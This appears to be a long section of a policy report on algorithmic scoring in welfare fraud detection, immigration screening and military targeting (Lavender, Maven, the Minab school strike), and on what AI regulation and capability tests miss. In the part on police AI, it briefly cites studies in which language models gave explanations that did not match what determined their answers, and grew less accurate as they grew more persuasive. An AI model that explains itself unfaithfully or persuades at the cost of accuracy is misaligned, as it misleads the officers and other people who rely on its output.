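| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against foreigners and the last against Dutch citizens. The rows conflict because the two groups have different base rates, as in the COMPAS dispute. The figures imply that investigators considered 47 percent of the Dutch applications and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating.

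Amsterdam chose to equalise the measure in the second row across groups, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice is defensible, but that measure shows a smaller gap than the one in the third row. Foreigners were 29 percent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged when everyone in each group was counted, and 70 percent more likely when only people who did not merit investigation were counted.

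The city then adjusted the training data by giving more weight to Western applicants caseworkers had found worth investigating and less to non-Western ones, and doing the opposite for applicants caseworkers had cleared. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data. When the city tested the retrained model, most of the gap had gone. However, the gap in the last row had grown, and so had the model's bias against full-time parents, which nobody had tried to correct.

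From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every incoming application in a live pilot. The City of Amsterdam had promised in the national algorithm register to decide afterwards whether the system served residents better. The model's bias had reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the chance of finding a faulty application barely changed. The city announced in November 2023 that it was abandoning the system.

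The model overestimated how many applications deserved a closer look because more than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of recipients. The city could have reduced the number of investigations by raising the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain. One possibility is that the city had tuned its correction to an earlier group of applicants who differed from the new ones.

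The trial is good evidence that bias tests on old data are not enough, even when a city is open and careful. It is weaker evidence that no fair model is possible, because it tested only one model in one city for three months. The caseworkers who took over again were not neutral either, since the city's earlier comparison found that they had wrongly investigated women more often than men.

Amsterdam at least checked its model for bias. Rotterdam told reporters that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

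### Models in use in Britain and Denmark

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. New claimants rely on these advances while they wait for their first payment. The department tested the model for fairness in early 2024 and found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It did not test for disparities by race or sex. The analysis became public in December 2024, after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it through a freedom-of-information request.

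The department defended its continued use of the model as reasonable and proportionate, and said that a member of staff always makes the final decision. It did not disclose which age groups and nationalities fared worse, arguing that fraudsters could exploit the details. The staff decision is a safeguard only if it corrects the disparity, and an analysis of the model's referrals cannot show whether it does. Even if it does, an innocent person whom the model flags may wait longer for money they need for food or rent.

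A second British system shows how performance can fall after a trial. In a pilot, 64 percent of the housing benefit claims that the department's software rated high-risk involved fraud or error. Over the next three years the share was only about a third, according to figures that Big Brother Watch obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and councils needlessly reviewed more than 200,000 claims.

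Denmark's "Model Abroad" is meant to find people who still receive benefits after emigrating without telling the authorities. It relies particularly on nationality. Fortune (2024) reports Amnesty International's finding that 90 percent of the cases the model prompted did not involve fraud. The model could still be more accurate than random checks. If only one recipient in 200 had secretly moved, a 10 percent success rate would be 20 times the rate from checking at random. Amnesty's stronger objection is that foreigners bear the burden of these checks because of their citizenship, and it wants Denmark to stop using such data altogether.

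### Screening travellers to Europe

ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, will require people who can visit most of Europe without a visa, such as Americans and Britons, to fill in an online form before they travel. Under the timetable the EU announced in 2025, the system opens in the last quarter of 2026, and for at least the first six months border guards can still admit people who have not applied.

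Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, software first compares each application with police, border and Interpol databases and with a watchlist of people suspected of terrorism or other serious crimes. It then applies "screening rules", which compare the applicant with profiles that point to a risk of illegal immigration, a security threat or an epidemic disease. A profile can combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The regulation forbids profiles based on race, religion or political opinion, or on age or sex alone.

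If nothing matches, the software grants the authorisation automatically. Otherwise, staff at Frontex, the EU's border agency, check the match and pass the case to officials in a member state, who decide. The officials may not refuse anyone just because a screening rule matched. A refused applicant can appeal in the country that made the decision. The refusal notice must state a ground, such as an illegal immigration risk, but that may tell the applicant little about which profile prompted the check.

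People write the fixed ETIAS screening rules using statistics, and the Dutch student grants case shows that such rules can select people by origin even when origin is not a criterion. ETIAS may go further, since its rules can use nationality directly. Because few travellers intend any harm, most matches will probably be false alarms.

The choice of statistics also risks creating a feedback loop. The regulation allows profiles to draw on unusually high rates of refusal at the border. Suppose that 2 percent of travellers in each of two groups have no right to enter, but guards question 10 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second. If questioning always reveals the truth, guards will refuse 0.2 percent of the first group and 0.1 percent of the second. The first group will look twice as risky, and a profile based on those figures will bring that group more scrutiny. Profiles may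 also draw on overstays, which are safer evidence because the EU's new entry and exit records cover everyone who crosses the border, whether or not a guard was suspicious.

### Sorting immigration cases in Britain

From 2015 the British Home Office used software to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. The rules relied partly on a list of suspect nationalities, and red applications got more scrutiny and were more likely to be refused. Those refusals then went into the statistics that helped put nationalities on the list, creating a feedback loop. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the tool in court. The Home Office withdrew it in August 2020, before a hearing, without accepting that it was discriminatory.

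A newer Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends which migrants officials should consider for removal or other enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International spent about a year obtaining documents about the tool through freedom-of-information requests and published them in late 2024. At that time, the tool covered about 41,000 people facing removal. Its data included ethnicity, health markers and criminal convictions.

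The Home Office says that IPIC follows fixed rules and only helps caseworkers organise their work, and that a person reviews every recommendation. The documents give reason to doubt how thorough these reviews are, because officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. In the experiment described in the International AI Safety Report, people corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. A fairer design would require reasons for both choices. The people whose cases IPIC ranks generally do not know about it, so they cannot correct mistakes in their data.

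The Home Office has also used a learned model to decide which couples to investigate for sham marriage. The Public Law Project obtained an internal assessment showing that the model referred couples at particularly high rates if one partner was Greek, Albanian, Bulgarian or Romanian. Investigations can delay a wedding and involve home visits, so a false referral harms even a couple who eventually marry.

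### Detention scores in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in 2013. Officers enter facts about an arrested migrant, such as criminal record and family ties, and software applies fixed rules to rate the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. The software originally recommended detention or release, and a supervisor made the decision.

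In 2017 ICE changed its risk-scoring software so that it could no longer recommend release. Through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the New York Civil Liberties Union found that ICE's New York office had released about 47 percent of people rated low-risk before the change and about 3 percent afterwards. The rate fell because ICE stopped letting a low rating lead to release, not because the migrants had become more dangerous or the ratings less accurate.

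A test of the score's accuracy would not have revealed this, because the fault was in how ICE used the ratings. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the New York office to consider each case individually. The score has mattered even less since July 2025, when ICE told its officers to treat most people who had entered the country illegally as ineligible for release on bond, no matter how long ago they arrived. Many federal judges have rejected that policy.

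## Target selection in war

Armed forces also use software to sort people and places. A traveller or benefit claimant who is wrongly flagged can at least appeal, but a person killed because of a false positive has no remedy. The evidence is also weaker than for civilian systems, because armies keep their data and test results secret and much of the public record relies on unnamed officers and officials.

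### From sensor data to a strike

Target selection starts with drone video, satellite images, radar signals, intercepted messages and phone records. Software sorts this material and produces a list of people or places, often in order of priority. Officers match each target with a weapon, estimate how many civilians would die, and approve or reject the strike. After a strike, analysts assess the damage and may put the target back on the list.

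Three kinds of software help select targets, and public accounts often confuse them. Object recognition labels what a picture shows, such as a truck or a missile launcher, and may mistake a tractor for a launcher. Person scoring rates how closely somebody resembles known fighters, and may pick out a police officer who phones the same people as a fighter does. Data-merging software puts reports from many sources on one map, and may display a record as entered, years after it stopped being true.

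Errors also build up along the chain. Suppose that nine in ten people on a list are fighters and that tracking software correctly identifies who is in a house nine times in ten. If the two errors are independent, only 81 strikes in 100 will hit a fighter.

### Lavender and Gospel

Most public information about Lavender, an Israeli system that rates people, comes from six intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. They spoke anonymously to the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. The AI Incident Database's *'Lavender'* (2024) reproduces the outlets' report.

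According to the officers, the army trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists features that could raise such a rating, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Many civilians also change phones and addresses often in wartime.

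A senior officer said that on days with too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The list held 37,000 people at its peak.

The reported error rate comes from a single check about two weeks into the war, when staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged 90 percent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. If this precision held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them did not belong there. Because Gaza has about 2.3 million residents, Lavender would have made that many errors by wrongly flagging only about one in 600 of those who were not militants.

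The true number may have been higher, since the sample came from one moment and the army sometimes lowered the threshold. An officer who worked with the team that trained Lavender also said that the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they counted some civilians as correct identifications.

After this check, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Confirming the target's sex could not catch what the same officer called the most common mistake, when a militant had given his phone to a son or brother. This goes beyond automation bias because, by this account, the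 army told its officers to treat the output as an order.

Many of the deaths did not depend on Lavender's errors. Two officers said that army commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. In 100 strikes, a 10 percent error rate would mean 10 misidentified people, while the lower limit would permit up to 1,500 civilian deaths even if every rating was correct.

Gospel, also called Habsora, selects buildings. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". A third system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when people on Lavender's list came home. The 10 percent error rate and the 20-second check apply only to Lavender, and the officers gave no comparable figures for Gospel.

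The Israeli military denies much of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it said that it does not use AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine every target independently. The denial that it uses such AI is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre, which +972 obtained on video. The speaker described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that staff rank the results and choose a threshold. The speaker also said that people make the decisions, so the lecture supports the officers' account of the scoring but not their account of the review.

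*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) suggests that the military described how officers were supposed to use these tools, while the officers described what happened under pressure. Israel struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. If ten military lawyers were on duty, as Elliott roughly estimates, each would have had about 17 minutes per target. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that anonymous sources are a poor basis for such conclusions.

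Elliott's point is also weaker as evidence about Lavender because those 100 hours came before the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with approval after two weeks. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems.

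### What Maven does

The American system Maven began in 2017 as object recognition for drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Palantir turned it into the Maven Smart System, which merges data from many sources and recommends how to attack a target. In late 2024 the military added Claude, a general-purpose model made by Anthropic. Commanders can now ask for lists of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance.

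Public accounts leave it unclear what each part of the system does. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report in the Philadelphia Inquirer, states that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them while planners prepared for war with Iran, and that Claude processes classified information. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

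| Function | Type of system |
|---|---|
| Recognising objects in images | Predictive |
| Putting data from many sources on one map | Data merging |
| Processing classified information | Generative, at least in part (Claude) |
| Ranking targets | Predictive in purpose; unclear whether Claude, another model or fixed rules compute the ranking |
| Suggesting units, weapons and routes of attack | Unclear |

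The only public accuracy figures concern object recognition. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven identified fewer than 30 percent correctly. These figures do not measure how often a site on Maven's ranked list was a lawful target.

### The strike on the Minab school

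The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help. That is one target every 86 seconds, but this rate doesn't show how much time officers had to review each one, because the two militaries had spent thousands of hours preparing target lists beforehand.

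On the first morning, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. O'Connor puts the toll at 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media have reported higher numbers.

The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes how, between 2013 and 2016, the building gained a fence, public entrances and brightly painted walls. These changes were visible in commercial satellite images, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as military. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that listing to produce coordinates without checking that it was current.

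Every site in the agency's target database has an assigned office that must keep its entry up to date. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have received a fresh review, given the speed and scale of the campaign. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

O'Connor summarises press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. The evidence for outdated intelligence is by far the strongest, while the reports conflict on AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software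 was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

An old record can cause such a mistake without any AI. In 1999 US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map. But software could have made the error at Minab harder to notice. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven copied the old label into a list of targets, where it would have looked like the result of fresh analysis. Checking this would require the records of what officers saw on their screens.

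The Pentagon had not released its findings as of 26 November. A preliminary inquiry found in March that US forces were probably responsible. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first report in April, and lawmakers say Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In July an official told KEYT that the case needed more study because the failures went back years. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect publication before the 3 November elections.

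### Which rules apply

The law of armed conflict covers every attack, regardless of the software used to plan it. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, and must do everything feasible to verify a target. If in doubt, they must presume that a person is a civilian and that a school is not a military site. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard the duty to verify as binding on all countries.

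*When Intelligence Fails* argues that US forces probably breached this duty at Minab, because they relied on years-old data about a fixed site that they could easily have checked. It doubts that the strike was a war crime under the Rome Statute, which requires intent. But in September 2026, UN-appointed experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House rejected the report.

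None of these duties sets a maximum error rate for software. A commander who knows that one in ten people on a list is there by mistake has a reason to check each name, but the law sets no minimum time for the check. The protocol also requires governments to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare, though lawyers disagree about whether this requirement covers software that only makes recommendations.

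Rules on autonomous weapons are more specific, but they cover a different kind of system. The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires such weapons to undergo realistic testing and to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve some of them before development and again before use.

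Lavender and Maven fall outside that definition as long as an officer approves each target. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates a commander has approved does not select its own target, even if software first proposed the site. Governments have held UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and their draft text similarly concerns systems that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. The EU's AI Act does not cover targeting software like Lavender and Maven either, because it exempts military systems.

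The line is drawn there because a treaty that covered all military decision support would also cover maps and databases, and few armies would accept it. But under the present definitions, a 20-second approval counts as human intervention, just as a full investigation does. A narrower rule could cover any software that proposes a person or place for attack. It could require armies to measure precision at the threshold they use and to show reviewers how old each record is.

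Some of these safeguards are technically simple. The Decoder reports a proposal to compare target lists automatically with public maps and send any mismatch to a person, which might have exposed the error at Minab. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. The Pentagon started a programme in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended it in 2025.

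Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither version specifies what the human must know or check. Both armies say people already made the final decisions in Gaza and Iran, so a promise in these terms would not require either army to change its procedures.

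## What tests and rules for general-purpose models detect and miss

Since ChatGPT appeared, governments and companies have introduced new controls on general-purpose models. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers test what a model can do before releasing it, and several have promised extra safeguards if a model could help build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Few of these controls apply to systems that score people for welfare fraud or match faces for the police, and fewer still would show how such systems fail.

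### Counting computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. For language models, engineers often use a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the published figure.

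The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that is hard to measure, the European Commission added two criteria in its July 2025 guidelines. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft set the compute threshold at 10²² FLOP, so the final version covers fewer models.

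Neither criterion is absolute. A model below the compute threshold can still qualify if it is general enough. But one above it does not qualify if its use is narrow, such as transcribing speech, sharpening images, forecasting the weather or playing games, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing this risk.

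The table shows how far predictive systems are from these thresholds. The figures for the vision model, Llama and GPT-4 are estimates from *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024).

| Model or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Rotterdam's fraud model (rough upper estimate) | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| A face matcher (invented example) | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| LVM-3B, a vision model | 7.6 × 10²¹ |
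| **EU line for general-purpose models** | **10²³** |
| Llama-3-70B, a language model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| **EU line for systemic risk** | **10²⁵** |
| GPT-4, a language model | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

The Rotterdam estimate assumes that the algorithm went through 315 facts about each of 12,707 cases at each of nine levels in 500 trees, which is about 18 billion steps. Even at a generous 1,000 operations per step, the total is less than one five-billionth of the EU threshold. The face matcher in the example uses 75 billion operations for each training photograph and goes through 40 million photographs 20 times.

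Lowering the compute threshold would not bring these systems under the rules, because they also fail the output criterion. A face matcher produces a similarity score and a fraud model produces a number between 0 and 1, however much compute their developers use.

A model's size is also a poor guide to its performance on a single task. Gupta and colleagues compared two models on image segmentation, which divides a picture into objects and has military uses such as targeting. The model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 out of 100 and the one with 3 billion scored 73.4, so a rule based on size would single out the worse model.

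Wang and colleagues point out that compute is easy for regulators to verify and that thresholds based on it let them intervene before a dangerous model reaches the public. They would still use these thresholds only as a last resort, because a small misinformation bot can do harm while a huge climate model is benign.

A developer whose model falls outside the definition does not have to document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy or publish a summary of the training data. Documentation might have helped in Rotterdam, where it could have shown that the label "yes fraud" included honest mistakes. But developers give the full documentation to regulators on request and a separate version to companies that build on the model, and they give neither to the people the model scores.

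### Testing what a model can do

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, apart from any particular use. Evaluators might ask it hundreds of questions about dangerous biology, or give it a computer system to break into. In red-teaming, experts try to make the model produce harmful or forbidden output. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes Garak, an automated scanner that the chipmaker NVIDIA runs to try known attacks on a language model.

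In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must carry out both kinds of test, and can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers must always assess under the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the code does not exclude discrimination. However, the safety chapter in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", such as a hiring product built on one of these models.

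Evaluators cannot run these tests on Rotterdam's fraud model, which takes 315 facts about a person and returns a number. It cannot answer questions about a virus or write malicious code. A useful test would give it cases with known answers and count its errors.

Laboratory testing can work well for predictive systems, as it has for face recognition. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software was in effect a capability evaluation, and it revealed a high error rate for Black women. It worked because the testers used faces, divided the results by group and tried several thresholds.

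### Company safety frameworks

Many leading developers have published safety frameworks since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines these as policies for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Under a typical framework, if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must add safeguards or withhold the model.

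The triggers mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that most frameworks have no trigger for discrimination. Those frameworks would not require a company to act just because its model disadvantaged Black people in housing or employment. The paper names two exceptions, NVIDIA and the Canadian company Cohere.

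NVIDIA lists "at-scale discrimination" among four hazards of frontier models. It rates its products from 1 to 5 on their intended use, abilities and autonomy, and uses the highest rating. Biometric identification gets a 4, so a police face matcher would need a detailed risk assessment and a senior manager's approval. Financial services get a 2, so a bank's fraud score might need only a record of its test results, unless its abilities or autonomy raised the rating. Simkin and colleagues consider intended use, abilities and autonomy a better guide to risk than compute.

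The weakness is in the next steps. For discrimination, NVIDIA's framework cites BBQ and BOLD, which look for biased language in text and cannot test a face matcher or a fraud score. Its formula for rating individual hazards also gives less weight to harm that builds up slowly:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Higher ratings mean worse hazards, so a hazard that is hard to detect gets a higher rating. A frequent, permanent and hidden harm is rated 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 0.5) = 25 if it is gradual and localized, and the maximum of 64 if it is instantaneous and random. Unfair scoring often resembles the harm rated 25.

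Cohere (2025) covers harm from ordinary use as well as deliberate misuse. Its framework gives the example of a model that summarises résumés for hiring managers, and rates both the likelihood and the severity of discrimination as high. It rates malicious code as unlikely in a business setting. Cohere also recognises that a model could do harm by refusing to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones. But some customers run its models on their own servers, where Cohere cannot see the data, so only the employer can find out whom the system disadvantaged.

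### What would have revealed the known failures

None of the predictive systems described so far would meet the EU's criteria for a general-purpose model, and triggers for weapons, cyberattack or loss of control would not have caught their failures. The table shows whether a capability evaluation or a red team would have caught them.

| Failure | Would testing the model reveal it? | What would |
|---|---|---|
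| Health algorithm trained on cost | No. It predicted cost well | Later health records, compared by race |
| Sepsis model with 88% false alerts | Only with data from the hospital that uses it | Local base rate and the diagnosis after each alert |
| COMPAS's unequal errors | Only with outcomes for each group; text benchmarks cannot | Court and jail records, with checks on how arrests relate to crime |
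| Patrols that follow their own records | No. The loop starts after deployment | Residents' crime reports, compared with patrol records |
| Cognitec's false positives for Black women | Yes, if evaluators test faces by group | Searches for people who are not in the database |
| New York police searching with photographs of lookalikes | In part. A red team could show the danger, but not that police were doing it | Search logs and supervisors' reviews |
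| Dutch parents repaying a whole benefit over one error | No. The rule was outside the model | Repayment demands and appeal records |
| Robodebt's averaged incomes | No. The scheme had no trained model | Payslips and the share of debts that people overturned |
| Amsterdam's bias reversing in use | No. The model had passed tests on old data | A live pilot with results by group |
| ICE ending release for low-risk people | No. The ratings were not at fault | Release rates at each rating, before and after the change |
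| Lavender's lowered threshold | No. Officers changed it during the war | A log of thresholds and independent checks at each one |
| The outdated record of the Minab school | No. The entry was years old | The age of each record and a comparison with public maps |

Most of the useful evidence comes from the place where an institution uses the system, partly because precision depends on the local base rate.

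Appeals bring in facts that the institution did not have, but they reveal only some of its errors. Suppose an agency stops payments to 10,000 people, 500 appeal and 300 win. An auditor then reviews 200 random cases from the 9,500 that were not appealed and finds mistakes in 40, or 20 percent. That suggests about 1,900 further errors, more than six times as many as the appeals exposed. People may fail to appeal because they are ill, do not understand the decision or cannot obtain the records.

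Tests for biological weapons risks can't be faulted for missing a wrongly stopped benefit payment, but a government would be mistaken to treat such tests as its safety policy for AI in general.

### Why older tests fit generative models badly

Methods for evaluating predictive systems also fit general-purpose models poorly. Wang and colleagues argue that regulators designed audits and impact assessments for predictive systems, which have a fixed task. An evaluator therefore knows what to measure, such as whether a borrower repaid, and can limit the test to the kinds of cases the system will handle. Another evaluator with the same data and measures can then repeat the test to check the result.

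A generative model has no fixed task, so evaluators test broad abilities, such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that do not resemble what customers do with the model. A customer can also change the model's behaviour with new instructions or further training. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt laws that rely on testing a model before release, such as California's vetoed bill SB 1047. They think nobody can judge most harms without knowing who uses the model, for what, and how.

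Responsibility is also harder to assign for general-purpose models. The developer of a fraud score usually works with the agency that will use it, so both can foresee who might be harmed. The developer of a general-purpose model may never learn that a landlord is using it to choose tenants, since one company may have adapted the model and another may have built it into the product the landlord uses.

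This account somewhat overstates what the older tests can detect. The health-cost algorithm had a fixed task, but a repeatable test of its forecasts would have missed the bias in the label it was trained to predict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that predictive systems fail when their training task differs from their intended use, but fixing the task does not by itself reveal that difference.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) apply a similar argument to policing. They examine four standards in official guidance on police AI: accuracy, freedom from bias, explanations and accountability. Each is easier to check when the output is a score.

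A language model's summary of a domestic violence case for an officer may be true in every sentence yet leave out the one threat that mattered, and no error rate captures that omission. Bias may appear in the choice of words, for example if the model calls one person "aggressive" and another "distressed" when both behaved the same way. The model can also explain its conclusion fluently, but Relins and Birks cite experiments in which such explanations did not match what had determined the answer.

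Human review also becomes harder. An officer can check a face match against an alibi, but can check a summary only by reading the whole file, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary. Relins and Birks also cite a study of 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

They recommend that police choose a narrow tool wherever one will do the job, and that forces pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed tests for specific police tasks. They also want an independent body with regulatory powers.

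In places, they overstate the contrast between the two kinds of AI. They describe human oversight of narrow tools as workable, but British inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a face match is not evidence. A pause on general-purpose models would not have helped there. Their argument is strongest for long written outputs and weaker when a language model answers with a yes, a no or a number, because an evaluator can count errors in those answers as with any other classifier.

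### Language models that score people

To screen job applicants with a language model, an employer can supply a job description and a résumé and instruct the model to answer yes or no. The model gives a probability to each possible next word. If "yes" gets 0.42 and "no" gets 0.28, software can calculate a score:

0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.6

The employer then sets a threshold and interviews everyone above it. A simpler product prompts the model for a score out of 100, which also gives the employer a predictive system.

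An employer needs no past cases to screen candidates with a general-purpose model. Rotterdam had to label 12,707 investigations to build its system, and those labels at least left a record of what the city meant by fraud. An employer who writes "choose the strongest candidates" has not defined strength, so the model relies on associations from its training text. The scores may also shift when the supplier updates the model or somebody rewrites the instruction.

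Companies already use models this way in hiring, lending and housing, as Wang and colleagues' examples show. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that many providers of general-purpose AI market their products for recruitment, human resources and public-sector decisions, but this marketing doesn't show how many applicants a model has rejected. It remains unclear whether Claude ranks military targets within Maven.

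The evidence of bias is clearer for the models than for employers' decisions. Relins and Birks describe a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues of language models that had passed standard bias tests, which use fairly direct questions. When the researchers used indirect measures, modelled on psychological tests of unconscious bias, they found that the models associated race with criminality and weapons. These associations measurably affected the models' decisions. A good result on a benchmark such as BBQ is therefore weak evidence that a hiring tool is fair.

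An employer could run a more relevant test by submitting each résumé twice and changing only the name. If the model passed 300 of 1,000 résumés with one set of names and 270 with the other, the second group would lose a tenth of its interviews because of the names alone. This test would not detect a penalty for career breaks, which may fall mostly on women. To detect that, the employer would need pass rates and later job performance by group, but it has no performance records for people it never hired.

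### Which rules apply to these uses

Under the AI Act, high-risk duties depend on a system's intended purpose, and high-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. It is less clear who bears those duties when a general-purpose product does the scoring. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* proposed an answer in May 2026.

If a company presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Terms of service that exclude sorting job applicants are not enough if the advertising shows the product doing it. DLA Piper thinks this may be a demanding standard for providers. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls this approach a very significant expansion that could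 cover chatbots and AI agents.

If the company does clearly exclude hiring and a recruiter uses the system for hiring anyway, the recruiter may take on the provider's duties by changing the system's purpose. This matters because the rules for models would hardly ever apply to the recruiter. A company that adapts a general-purpose model becomes a model provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. By the earlier formula, further training a 10-billion-parameter model on 12,000 résumés of 1,000 tokens each takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the original training took 10²⁴ FLOP, that is less than 1/400,000 of the limit.

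The draft also deals with some ways around the rules. Hogan Lovells explains that a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by leaving the final decision to a person. If one component summarises résumés and another ranks them, regulators should assess the two together. A credit score is still a credit score if it is given as a label or a ranking. Some narrow tools may be exempt, such as software that only checks an applicant's professional qualifications against an official register.

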